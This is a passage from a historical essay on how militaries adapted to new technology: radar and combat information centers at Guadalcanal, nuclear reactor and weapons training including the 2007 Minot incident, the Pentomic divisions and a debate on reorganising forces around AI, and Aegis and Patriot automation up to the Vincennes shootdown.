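Accounts differ on the reason for the order. Haley (2026), in *Adaptation in Ambiguity*, traces it to a rumour that the Japanese could detect SC transmissions, but finds no conclusive evidence that they could. The navy historians Utz, Roland and Nasuti (2018), in *What the Navy Learned from Guadalcanal*, write that Scott distrusted radar after Savo and did not fully understand the differences between the sets. Both explanations may be right. The order probably did little harm, because the SC was the poorer set and Scott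 planned to rely on reports from his two cruisers with SG radar. The difficulty was getting those reports to him in a form he could use.

At 11:26 p.m. radar operators on the cruiser *Salt Lake City* had three contacts at 16,000 yards. Six minutes later Scott ordered the column to reverse course. The *San Francisco* turned too soon, leaving the three leading destroyers out of position, and they hurried along the column's side to regain their place. The *Boise* and *Helena* then detected ships about 14,000 yards away, which Scott suspected were his own destroyers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, some radar reports also gave compass bearings while others gave bearings relative to the ship's heading. The *Boise*'s contact bore 295 degrees by compass, which was 65 degrees off the bow of a ship steering 230. Anyone who mistook 65 for the compass bearing would have looked almost directly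 astern.

At 11:46 the *Helena* asked permission to open fire. Scott thought the ship wanted him to acknowledge its earlier report and answered "Roger". The *Helena* took this as permission and fired. The Japanese admiral, Goto Aritomo, believed his own side was shelling him. He died of his wounds. The Japanese lost a cruiser and a destroyer. One American destroyer sank after both sides hit it, and American shells also hit another.

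Utz and colleagues think the victory led the navy to conclude wrongly that a tight column worked and radar was unreliable. Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan used a similar column on the night of 12 November and ran into the Japanese at such close range that his formation fell apart. He and Scott were killed, though their ships turned back a force sent to bombard the airfield. Two nights later Rear Admiral Willis Lee, a gunnery expert who knew his radar well, won a battleship action with radar-directed fire.

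### Tassafaronga and the familiar account

At Tassafaronga on 30 November, the Americans had the warning they had lacked at Savo. The flagship's radar detected eight Japanese destroyers at about 23,000 yards. Rear Admiral Carleton Wright commanded five cruisers and six destroyers, and he had inherited a sound plan from Rear Admiral Thomas Kinkaid, whom he had replaced two days earlier. Under the plan, the destroyers would attack first with torpedoes, and the cruisers would open fire from beyond torpedo range.

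About ten minutes after the first contact, Commander William Cole in the leading destroyer, the *Fletcher*, asked permission to launch torpedoes. Wright thought the range was too great and took about four minutes to agree. By then the Japanese ships were passing, so the torpedoes had to chase them. Wright's cruisers opened fire almost immediately, and their gun flashes gave the Japanese a target. Japanese torpedoes hit four cruisers, one of which sank. The Americans sank one destroyer.

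The familiar account, in which American admirals neglected a decisive instrument in the SG radar, fits only some of these battles. It fits Cape Esperance fairly well, and Callaghan's battle too, but the pickets at Savo had no SG, and Wright knew about the enemy early at Tassafaronga and still lost. Heinz (2025), in *SG Radar in the Solomon Islands Campaign*, calls the first attempts to use radar in surface actions disappointing, and says they led the navy to develop a standard organisation for gathering and analysing information. The lack of such an organisation explains the evidence better than the stubbornness of admirals does. Better radar would have helped the *Blue*, but Scott needed someone to combine reports from different ships, and Wright needed to understand how little time the torpedo attack allowed him.

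### Nimitz's order

Before Tassafaronga, Admiral Chester Nimitz's staff at Pearl Harbor had reached a similar conclusion from reports of the earlier battles. Hone (2017) explains in *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* that captains had enough information but could not combine it fast enough, so they fought by what they could see. In November 1942 Nimitz ordered every ship to set up a combat information center (CIC), a room and team to receive reports, judge them and pass on the result. He let each ship decide how to arrange its CIC, and the ships compared results.

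The *Fletcher* had already improvised a combat information center (CIC). During Callaghan's battle its executive officer, Lieutenant Commander Joseph Wylie, stood at the edge of the radar room, watched the screens and told Cole and the weapons officers what was happening. The navy brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to help turn this into a method, and the Pacific Fleet issued a CIC handbook for destroyers in June 1943. A CIC could not solve every problem, however. At Tassafaronga the *Fletcher* had found its target in time, but Cole needed an admiral's permission to attack.

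The fleet opened a CIC school at Pearl Harbor, where more than a quarter of the selected students reportedly failed. If the figure is right, general ability was a poor predictor of who could piece together a picture of a battle from several voices and a moving plot. By late 1943 Wylie was running a school in the combat zone for captains and their crews, and another school in Florida trained people to stand CIC watches.

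A CIC could not help a captain who did not know what the next ship would do. Before the war each admiral had written his own tactics and taught them to his ships, which encouraged experiment but took time. Off Guadalcanal, admirals often led ships they had met days before. In June 1943 the fleet issued a common tactical doctrine called PAC-10, which allowed ships to join a new force without many special instructions. The older freedom did produce new methods quickly, as Hone argues. But it also meant that Callaghan and Wright went into battle with captains who barely knew them, and the fleet deliberately gave up some of that freedom with PAC-10.

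### From scope to captain

By 1945 a model light cruiser had 27 people at battle stations in its combat information center (CIC), according to the navy magazine *CIC* (1945). The U.S. Fleet's *CIC Manual* defined their posts. Information about a contact passed from the radar screen to a plot, then to an officer called the evaluator, and then to the captain.

| Post | Work on a contact | Knowledge needed |
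|---|---|---|
| Radar technician | Kept the sets working and traced faults | Electronics |
| Radar operator | Read range and bearing from the scope and reported them by telephone | How a ship's echo differs from an island's |
| Plotter | Marked each report with its time and worked out course and speed | Plotting, and which marks belong to the same ship |
| Evaluator | Compared the plot with lookouts' and radio reports, judged what the contact was and suggested a response | Tactics, and the weaknesses of each source |
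| Captain | Decided whether to turn, fire or wait | How far to trust the CIC's picture |

An operator might report a ship dead ahead at 18,000 yards, and three minutes later at 15,000. Sailors divide the yards covered in three minutes by 100 to get the speed in knots, so the ships are closing at 30 knots. If the plotter's own ship is doing 20 and the other is heading straight for it, the other is doing about 10. The evaluator then asks whether any friendly ship should be there and whether a lookout has seen anything. Meanwhile, a gunnery officer in the room passes the range and bearing to the guns. Radar operators changed places every twenty or thirty minutes to rest their eyes.

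The evaluator's post was the hardest to fill. An evaluator needed tactical experience, and the officers who knew CIC work best often had none. The carrier *Wasp*'s CIC officers at one time included a college professor, a lawyer and a meat salesman. Most cruisers, battleships and destroyers therefore gave the job to the executive officer. *CIC* called this a stopgap, because executive officers had not had time to learn CIC work thoroughly. Their rank did help, because a captain on a dark bridge had to act on a description of ships he could not see, and he gave more weight to a commander's word than to a newly trained reservist's. Aegis, the computerised successor to the manual plot, later automated much of the plotters' work.

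### Night actions in 1943

The new organisation did not bring immediate victory. In July 1943 Japanese torpedoes sank the *Helena* in Kula Gulf. A week later, off Kolombangara, they damaged three Allied cruisers and sank a destroyer. In the second battle, Japanese ships returned with reloaded torpedo tubes, and Rear Admiral Walden Ainsworth held his fire while his staff tried to work out whether the radar contact was his own destroyers.

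Results improved when destroyers fought without cruisers. Captain Arleigh Burke and his captains had worked out tactics in which one division of destroyers attacked with torpedoes while a second stood off and then struck from another direction. In the dark, this depended on every captain knowing where both divisions were. On 6 August, Commander Frederick Moosbrugger used the method in Vella Gulf with six destroyers against four Japanese destroyers. His ships found the enemy by radar and launched torpedoes before opening fire with their guns. They sank three of the destroyers, which were carrying troops, and lost no ships.

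On 25 November Burke's five destroyers met five Japanese destroyers off Cape St George, sank three and took no damage. He reported that "at no time was there confusion or lack of knowledge". Utz and colleagues say CICs received special credit for both victories. The navy's historians may favour their own service's reforms, but Burke's tactics would have been very hard to carry out without a shared picture of the battle.

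Other changes also helped. All Burke's destroyers had SG radar, and the navy had corrected serious faults in its torpedoes by October. Burke had also rehearsed his orders with his captains many times. Japanese lookouts had become much less effective. At Savo they had spotted a cruiser at 18,000 yards on a moonless night, but off Cape St George they failed to see Burke's ships until they were within 5,000 yards. Severini and Biddle attribute the difference to the crews' proficiency, since their optical equipment had hardly changed. The two victories are therefore good evidence that CICs worked, but CICs would probably have achieved less against the crews who fought at Savo.

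## Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons

The US Navy improved its radar teams by comparing one night battle with the next, but nobody could learn to run a submarine's reactor or look after hydrogen bombs that way. A single bad accident might have ended the programme, and a service that has no accidents gets little warning that its skills are declining. The navy designed its reactor training around these problems from the beginning. The US Air Force kept similarly strict rules for its nuclear weapons during the Cold War but let them slip afterwards, and in 2007 one of its bombers carried six nuclear warheads across the country without the crew knowing. The US Army made a different mistake in the 1950s, when it rebuilt its divisions around nuclear weapons before anyone knew whether it could use them in battle.

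### Rickover's system

In 1946 the navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and several colleagues to the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how reactors work. Two years later it put him in charge of a new nuclear power branch, which he ran for more than 33 years. Rickover was an engineering duty officer, a specialist who could not command at sea, and he could have reserved the reactors for specialists like himself. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, such specialists played a large part in designing and maintaining the plants, but Rickover trained line officers to run them. He trained these officers before they took over the reactors, whereas after the merger of 1899 line officers had taken on the engineers' duties before they had the engineers' training.

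Rickover began by interviewing every officer candidate himself, and became notorious for his merciless questioning, according to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Those he accepted went to school. Officers now spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, South Carolina, studying reactor physics, thermodynamics and electrical engineering at graduate level, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the organisation he founded. Enlisted sailors first attend a trade school, then take a 24-week course at the level of the first year of college. Rickover wanted operators to understand the reason for each step as well as which step to take.

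Both groups then spend 24 weeks at a working reactor, either on a moored training ship at Charleston or at a plant on land in New York State. They stand watch with an instructor beside them and practise handling emergencies as well as normal operation. Everyone must qualify on a live reactor before joining a ship, so beginners make their early mistakes in front of an expert and on or close to shore. The two stages take about eleven months.

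Once on board, newcomers must qualify again on their own ship's plant, then continue with lectures and emergency drills. Officers must later pass a comprehensive engineering examination set by the programme's headquarters. Anyone due to command a nuclear-powered ship must also complete an advanced course at headquarters. This includes captains of aircraft carriers, who must by law be flyers, so experienced pilots have to study reactors. Submarine officers alternate between engineering and other duties, and the navy tries to pair a captain from one background with a second-in-command from the other.

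The same organisation is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal. Its headquarters makes the major technical decisions, sets the standards, trains the operators and keeps its own representatives in the shipyards and laboratories. If operators at sea keep misusing a valve, headquarters can change the valve, the instructions or the training. No office had that power over American tanks in the 1920s. In February 1982, the day after Rickover retired, President Ronald Reagan signed an executive order that formalised the arrangement, so it no longer depended on Rickover personally. The order provided for a single director serving an eight-year term.

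### The record and its price

By December 2024 the programme was operating 97 reactors and had logged more than 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) puts the distance at more than 179 million miles. The Department of Energy says no American vessel has had a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment. All three organisations have an interest in the claim, but nuclear-powered ships visit ports in more than 50 countries, where a serious release would be hard to hide.

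It is hard to tell how much of the navy's safety record is due to training and how much to reactor design. The navy's reactors are small, fairly simple and stable enough to handle sudden changes in power without immediate action by the crew. After trying a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine *Seawolf*, Rickover chose water-cooled designs for every later ship. Britain has operated nuclear submarines since 1963 under captains from the warfare branch, with separate engineers running the reactors, and has had no publicly known reactor accident that harmed the public. Its experience suggests that a navy can run reactors safely without making every captain a reactor engineer.

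The record also covers only harm from reactors. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 men aboard. A leak probably shut down the reactor, and the crew could not restore power in time to save the ship. In 2007 sailors on the submarine *Hampton* skipped required tests of the reactor's cooling water and forged the records. A routine examination under Rickover's system uncovered the lapse before anyone was harmed, and the navy removed the captain.

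This record depends on people who are hard to train and keep, and who work long hours. Some candidates fail after months of expensive schooling, and civilian power companies want the skills of those who succeed. In 1969 Congress began offering nuclear-trained submarine officers a bonus to stay, and the programme still advertises entry bonuses and special pay for enlisted sailors. For decades submarine crews lived on an 18-hour day, with six hours on watch and twelve to maintain equipment, study, drill and sleep. In port, somebody must still watch the reactor after much of the crew has gone home.

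Critics have also argued that officers who spend so much time on the reactor learn too little about fighting the ship. Much of the American criticism contrasts them with British submariners, who must pass a famously hard command course that concentrates on tactics. Peacetime evidence for this criticism is thin. In 2021 the submarine *Connecticut* hit an underwater mountain in the South China Sea, and navy investigators blamed poor navigation planning and watchkeeping. The accident shows that a reactor-trained captain can neglect other parts of the job, but surface ships whose officers have far less engineering training run aground too. The system takes time from tactics, and the navy has accepted that because a reactor accident could force it to give up its whole nuclear fleet.

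### Three safeguards for weapons

Reactor crews practise on the real machine every day, but nuclear weapons crews hope never to use theirs, so for weapons the services rely on rules that guard against particular kinds of failure.

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against a lone saboteur or thief, and against mistakes that a competent colleague would notice.

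Reliability screening is meant to keep unfit people from working with nuclear weapons. The services check candidates' medical, personal and disciplinary records before assigning them to this work. Supervisors then watch for problems such as drinking, drug use, debt or emotional strain, and a commander can suspend a person from nuclear duty at once.

Inspections with little or no notice reveal a gradual decline in standards that everyone in a unit has come to regard as normal. Strategic Air Command, which ran the air force's bombers and long-range missiles during the Cold War, gave units less than an hour's warning. Units had no time to prepare, so the inspectors saw their ordinary standard of work.

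These safeguards are much weaker against a group of reliable people who all believe that the missile in front of them is empty. The two-person rule applies only after somebody recognises a nuclear weapon.

### Minot to Barksdale, check by check

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 left Minot, an air force base in North Dakota, with twelve cruise missiles under its wings and flew them to Barksdale, a bomber base in Louisiana. The air force was moving missiles between the bases after replacing their nuclear warheads with inert payloads, but six of the twelve, all on the same rack, still had their nuclear warheads.

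The error began with a change to the schedule. According to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a group of expert advisers to the Pentagon, munitions staff at Minot decided to replace one pylon with another whose parts were closer to their expiry date. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for daily work. The original pylon was no longer due to leave, so nobody removed its warheads, but the handling crew collected it anyway.

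Armed and inert missiles look alike from outside, so a person has to look through a small window in each one to tell which it is. Four groups were supposed to check what the missiles contained before the aircraft took off.

The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, should have checked every weapon inside before anyone did anything else. The check takes about 45 minutes, and to save time, crews at Minot had begun routinely hitching up the trailers before it was finished. The base had once marked inert pylons with placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 it used only a single sheet of paper. The breakout crew did not check properly and missed the warheads.

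The convoy crew, which towed the missiles to the aircraft, should have verified the payload before connecting the trailer but did not. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin listed further omissions, and an air force general agreed that the list was broadly accurate. A deputy maintenance chief had noticed that the pylon's number was wrong but had not told a supervisor. The munitions scheduling office had allowed the pylon to move without confirming its status.

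At the aircraft, the crew chief signed for the load without checking it. Accounts differ on whether this broke a rule. The Defense Science Board holds that the same checklist applied whatever the missiles contained. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in the air force study *Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components*, found no technical order requiring the crew chief to check a load that everyone expected to be inert. The study, which dates the flight a day later, adds that Minot's crew chiefs had no training in nuclear weapons, whereas Barksdale had a nuclear-trained loader sign. The people who loaded the missiles did not check them either, and somebody had removed that step from their checklist at some point in the previous ten years.

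The aircrew was responsible for the last check. Two navigators should have inspected every missile, but only one did any checking, and he looked at a single missile on the pylon that carried no warheads. Picking a missile at random would have given him an even chance of finding a warhead, and checking one on each pylon would have been certain to reveal one.

The bomber then sat at Barksdale for nine hours without the guard that nuclear weapons require. The local convoy crew that came to collect the missiles followed its checklist, looked through the windows and raised the alarm. By then the warheads had been missing for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing.

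If each of four checkers overlooks a warhead one time in ten and they work independently, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. If each assumes that somebody else has already looked, four checks are little better than one. At Minot everybody assumed that the missiles were inert, and their habits reflected that. Checking them required hardly any technical knowledge, as the crew at Barksdale showed.

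The general who led the air force's investigation estimated that about 25 people had failed in some duty. The air force temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear work and removed seven leaders, including the wing commander. Its witnesses told the Senate that the cause was a breakdown of leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases, and a declining focus on the nuclear mission. It is hard to accept that the problem was limited to a small group, because the Defense Science Board interviewed other crews and found them confused about the same procedures. Some did not think that "verify" meant looking. The board also found that the air force had stopped requiring a signature and a check of serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands, though it still required both for the warheads of land-based missiles.

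### Fuzes sent as batteries

A second error came to light in March 2008. The air force had sent Taiwan four nose sections from Minuteman nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. The nose sections contained the fuzes that set off the warhead.

Spencer and colleagues trace the mistake to 2005, when a computer that balanced stocks across the air force ordered ten of the sections for a base in Wyoming. Four days after they arrived, a manager three months into the job decided that the base had too many and sent four to a warehouse in Utah. The base did not label the container properly, and nobody there asked why no receipt had come back. The warehouse staff never opened the container to read the papers inside. When a scan of the barcode failed, they guessed an identification number, which belonged to a helicopter battery. Taiwan had ordered 135 of those batteries. Taiwan reported the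 error in January 2007, but the American government took fourteen months to acknowledge it.

Supply clerks made these mistakes, and more training in nuclear physics would not have prevented them. The conditions for the mistakes went back to the 1990s, when the air force closed the centre in San Antonio that managed its nuclear equipment and moved about 12,000 kinds of nuclear-related items into the ordinary supply system. Staff in that system treated a fuze much like any other spare part.

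### How the expertise decayed

In June 2008 Secretary of Defense Robert Gates forced out the air force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. He then asked James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, to lead the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management. Its report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), describes fifteen years of decisions that mostly seemed reasonable at the time.

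The air force had abolished Strategic Air Command in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. It eventually moved the missiles to a command devoted to space, and the bombers to the fighters' command, which was busy with wars in the Gulf, the Balkans and Afghanistan. No single command was responsible for nuclear weapons any longer. The air force merged or closed several of the bomber force's schools. In 1992 a new bomber crew practiced nuclear missions on ten of its twelve training flights, but by 2006 crews commonly arrived at their units qualified only for conventional war.

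Between 2000 and 2007, bomber navigators with nuclear experience also had promotion rates 4 to 14 per cent below the air force average. The most senior staff officers who worked on nuclear matters every day had once been generals and admirals, but were now mostly colonels and navy captains. Spencer and colleagues report that commanders told airmen at nuclear bases that they were in a "sunset business". This pattern fits Rosen's account of military change, which predicts that officers will leave a field that offers no route to high rank. It also fits Kuo's warning that services strip resources from older skills to pay for newer ones, although here the air force was using the newer skills in combat every week.

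Inspectors should have noticed these lapses, but by 2008 a "no-notice" inspection came with 72 hours' warning, and a test of a unit's full readiness for nuclear war might come only once in five years. The inspectors' average nuclear experience had fallen from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 in 2007. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) points out that they regularly examined the steps that went wrong at Minot, yet never questioned the disappearance of the custody signatures. After the incident, 20 of the next 21 inspections ended in a satisfactory rating, although inspectors from a separate defence agency who took part thought that five of the units had failed.

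The navy did better with its submarine-launched missiles. The task force's second volume, *Review of the DoD Nuclear Mission* (2008), found that the navy had kept its commitment despite some "fraying around the edges". Schlesinger credited high morale and the navy's separation of the mission from its other work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Giving Credit Where Credit is Due*. The submarines also had an easier job, because their crews had one mission and carried the same weapons from one patrol to the next, whereas B-52 crews told the Defense Science Board that nuclear work took only 5 to 20 per cent of their time.

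The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that some of the Schlesinger task force's recommendations had more to do with promoting nuclear weapons than with handling them safely. This is a fair criticism of the task force's advice on new weapons and on deployments in Europe, but it does not affect the evidence on lost schools, inspectors and careers.

### A new command and an old temptation

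The task force wanted one command responsible for all the air force's nuclear forces. The air force created Global Strike Command, which started work in August 2009 and took over the land-based missiles and the nuclear-capable bombers. Units had already begun to fail stricter inspections, including the missile wings at Minot and at Malmstrom in Montana, The Washington Times (2009) reported. But by 2011 the Defense Science Board was recommending fewer inspections, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*.

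In January 2014 the air force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom had been cheating on their monthly proficiency test. Investigators looking into drug use had found that officers were texting one another the answers. Within weeks the air force had suspended 92 of the wing's roughly 190 launch officers. It later removed nine of the wing's leaders, and the wing commander resigned.

The pass mark was 90 per cent, and most of the officers could probably have passed without cheating. They told investigators that they cheated to score 100, because commanders used the scores to decide who deserved promotion. The test was originally meant to find out what crews did not know, but once careers depended on perfect scores, officers could not risk revealing a gap, and commanders lost that information. In response, the air force made the test pass or fail, offered missile officers more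 money and moved more of the assessment into simulators.

This scandal is more troubling than Minot in one respect, because the Defense Science Board had found the missile force still tightly focused on its nuclear mission in 2008, and by 2014 the force had its own command. A review ordered by Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel found that crews at the three missile bases shared one set of tools for attaching warheads and sent it to one another by FedEx. Reorganisation had given the missile force an advocate, but not yet enough equipment or good reasons for its people to stay.

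Sailors cheated on Rickover's examinations too. A few weeks after the Malmstrom announcement, the navy disclosed that instructors at its Charleston training reactor had been sharing answers to a written examination. The cheating had lasted at least seven years, and the navy expelled at least 34 sailors. But reactor operators also have to demonstrate their skill on a running plant, where a list of answers helps much less.

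### What depends on a stable machine with one owner

A year of schooling is worthwhile for the nuclear navy because most of what a sailor learns about the plant at twenty will still be useful at forty. The navy has used the same basic type of reactor since the 1950s, and the reactors in its *Virginia*-class submarines should run for the ship's 33-year life without refuelling. A training reactor on shore also makes sense only if it closely resembles the ones at sea. If an armed force buys a commercial AI model, the supplier may replace it before a year-long course ends.

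Control from design to disposal depends on ownership. The navy is the only customer for its reactors, the government owns the laboratories, and many of the suppliers have worked for the programme for decades. Headquarters can therefore demand to know how every part works and refuse any change it dislikes. A service that shares a supplier with millions of civilian customers has much less power to do this, and may not even learn how the product was made.

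Detailed checklists work only when the task stays the same for years. The air force could specify exactly how to move a cruise missile, but it mistakenly let individual bases shorten the procedure without anyone higher up weighing the risk.

The other features are easier to copy because they do not require the state to own the machine. Any service can choose people carefully, examine them on the equipment they will actually use and test them again when they change posts. It can refuse command to officers who have not qualified, and it can inspect without warning. These measures take more work when a technology changes fast, because instructors must keep rewriting the examinations.

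### The Pentomic divisions

The army mistimed its adaptation to nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Its planners expected the next war to involve many small nuclear weapons, which would destroy any large concentration of troops. From about 1957 the army therefore replaced the three regiments in each infantry division with five smaller "battle groups", which could spread out, survive a nuclear strike and come together to attack. It called the new divisions Pentomic, from the Greek for five and "atomic". The army was also short of money, because President Eisenhower's defence policy favoured the air force's bombers, and generals wanted to show that soldiers had a place in an atomic war. Kuo counts the army's redesigns of this period among his cases of harmful innovation.

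*The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) uses the episode to argue that the American military should not yet reorganise around AI. Plummer, a former army officer and defence official who now works for an AI policy group, argues that tactical nuclear weapons proved politically unusable and that the divisions built around them were bad at everything else. The battle groups were too small for prolonged fighting, and their scattered command posts could not direct them effectively. The army gave up the design in the early 1960s.

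Plummer's history is sound in outline, though some details need correcting. Plummer says the transformation took nearly a decade and blames the Pentagon's planning and budgeting process, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced that process only in 1961, when the army was already preparing to replace the Pentomic divisions. No Pentomic division fought a war, so the evidence of their weakness comes from exercises and officers' judgment. The United States also kept thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe long after the divisions had gone, which strengthens Plummer's argument because it shows that an army can keep a new weapon without rebuilding itself around it.

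Plummer thinks a reorganisation would require confidence that AI is both revolutionary and reliable in war, and sees it as neither. Language models invent facts, and enemies will feed AI systems false or damaged data. In one test, marines hidden under a cardboard box got past an autonomous system's sensors. Plummer would use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, and would have Congress pay to replace outdated computer systems. Under this plan, independent testers would try to break any AI system before it helped choose or attack targets, and operators would experiment with new systems in the field. The Secretary of Defense would hold back any plan to reorganise the forces around these tools until the operators trusted them.

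AI has improved considerably since Plummer wrote in December 2025, so Plummer's list of its weaknesses will go out of date sooner than the point about deception, which an enemy can always attempt. The main difficulty is that waiting also has drawbacks. Expertise takes far longer to build than software, as British naval planners found with their engineers. The US Navy had experienced carrier captains in 1941 because it had opened a path to command for aviators while its carriers were still weak, whereas the US Army had to build an armoured force in a hurry in 1940. Operators are also unlikely to trust AI tools that their units seldom use, so a rule that trust must come before change could postpone change indefinitely.

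Plummer's field experiments would answer part of this objection, and the Pentomic case suggests how to answer the rest. The army did damage by dismantling regiments that worked, and it needed years to replace them with a better structure. Opening a school or creating a small career field leaves existing units intact. If the technology disappoints, the service can close the course, having wasted some salaries and classrooms.

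## Automated air defence: Aegis and Patriot

Reactor operators spend about a year learning a plant that will hardly change during their careers, while air-defence crews have to judge aircraft they cannot see, often within a minute or two. Their computer may already have labelled an aircraft an enemy and may fire unless somebody stops it. The US Navy's Aegis entered service in 1983 and the US Army's Patriot in 1984. Both have shot down aircraft that posed no threat, and the inquiries recorded in unusual detail what the computers had detected and what the crews believed.

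### From radar contact to missile

Aegis combines the radar, computers and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer. When the radar finds an aircraft, the computers give it a track number and keep calculating its position, course, speed and height. The ship also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a device on the aircraft answers with a code. Some types of code are only for military aircraft, but airliners and military aircraft both use the type called Mode III. A crew member in the combat information center, or a rule the crew has entered in the computer, then labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile. If the crew fires, a second radar lights up the target so the missile can find it.

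Patriot works similarly on land, with a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer also sorts tracks by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's signal. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, compares the settings of the two systems.

| Setting | Aegis | Patriot | Work left to people |
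|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Tracks the contact | Tracks the contact | Weigh its position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions, then label it |
| Automatic identification | Labels tracks by rules the crew has switched on | Labels tracks itself | Check the labels |
| Assisted firing | Picks out threats and alerts the crew | Picks out threats and ranks them | Order each shot |
| Automatic firing | Fires at tracks that meet set conditions | Fires at tracks that meet set conditions | Stop a shot that looks wrong |

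An Aegis crew can switch on its identification rules one at a time, whereas Patriot's automatic firing was mostly all or nothing, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic for automatic firing came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard posed little risk to friendly aircraft, but Patriot operates much lower, where many may be flying.

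When the army first issued Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic firing. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the defence, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the army left the war too confident in that mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the dangers, but could not persuade the officers who developed the system and its training.

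### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded every track second by second. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

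| Time (GMT) | Distance | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | New track, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet and climbing, same code | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet and climbing | The captain told headquarters that he meant to fire at 20 miles; an officer called out that it might be an airliner |
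| 06:52 | 20 miles | About 10,000 feet and climbing | The captain held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet and climbing | Soon afterwards, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet and climbing | The ship fired two missiles |

The military code came from a separate device. Aegis matched IFF replies to tracks automatically, and for this aircraft it recorded only the Mode III code. The identification supervisor also had an indicator that displayed replies from one patch of sky, and he had to move that patch by hand. He set it on the airliner at take-off and did not move it for almost 90 seconds, while the aircraft flew about seven miles towards the ship. The investigators concluded that the indicator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the weather that day let radio signals travel unusually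 far. The indicator displayed code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Soon people were repeating "F-14" on the internal voice circuits, and an operator added the label to a large screen.

The false descent is harder to explain. The petty officer who reported it had a console that showed the altitude rising. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have misread his console, or called out only the distance as it fell from 11 to 10 to 9, while others took the numbers for thousands of feet.

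A change in the airliner's track number may have added to the confusion. The ship first tracked it as 4474 and then as 4131. At 06:52 one operator called up the old number for five seconds and got data on a different aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 380. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but an operator could still have looked up the wrong number.

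Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. The large screens in front of him could not display altitude, and he did not normally use his own console readout. He relied on an experienced air-warfare officer who had served in the ship for five years. That officer could have checked the altitude on his console, but he passed on the petty officer's reports, which had turned into shouting. The officer told the investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

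Rogers had moved this officer from the ship's usual air-warfare post to one that covered the whole force, where he also had to talk to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, took the old post. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought the change had removed a check on the reports. Nobody on the *Vincennes* provided the check that the evaluator had provided in the CICs of 1943.

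The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, did not have Aegis. Its captain saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and was not using a fighter's radar. His decision was easier than that of Rogers, who was already in a gun battle, had the aircraft coming straight at him, and had less than a minute to make the final choice. Rogers had also held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and his air-warfare officer wanted to shoot, because his ship had detected no radar signals from it.

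The crew's mistaken version quickly became the official one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the aircraft had been diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The tapes contradicted all three claims. Crowe later endorsed the finding that nobody aboard the cruiser was culpable and mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. In 1992 he acknowledged that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters when it fired. The investigation is therefore more reliable on what Aegis recorded than on who was to blame.

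### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Recent summaries overstate what Aegis did. CSET's study reports that the system identified the aircraft as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds that the crew rejected this identification, and treats the case as an example of algorithm aversion.

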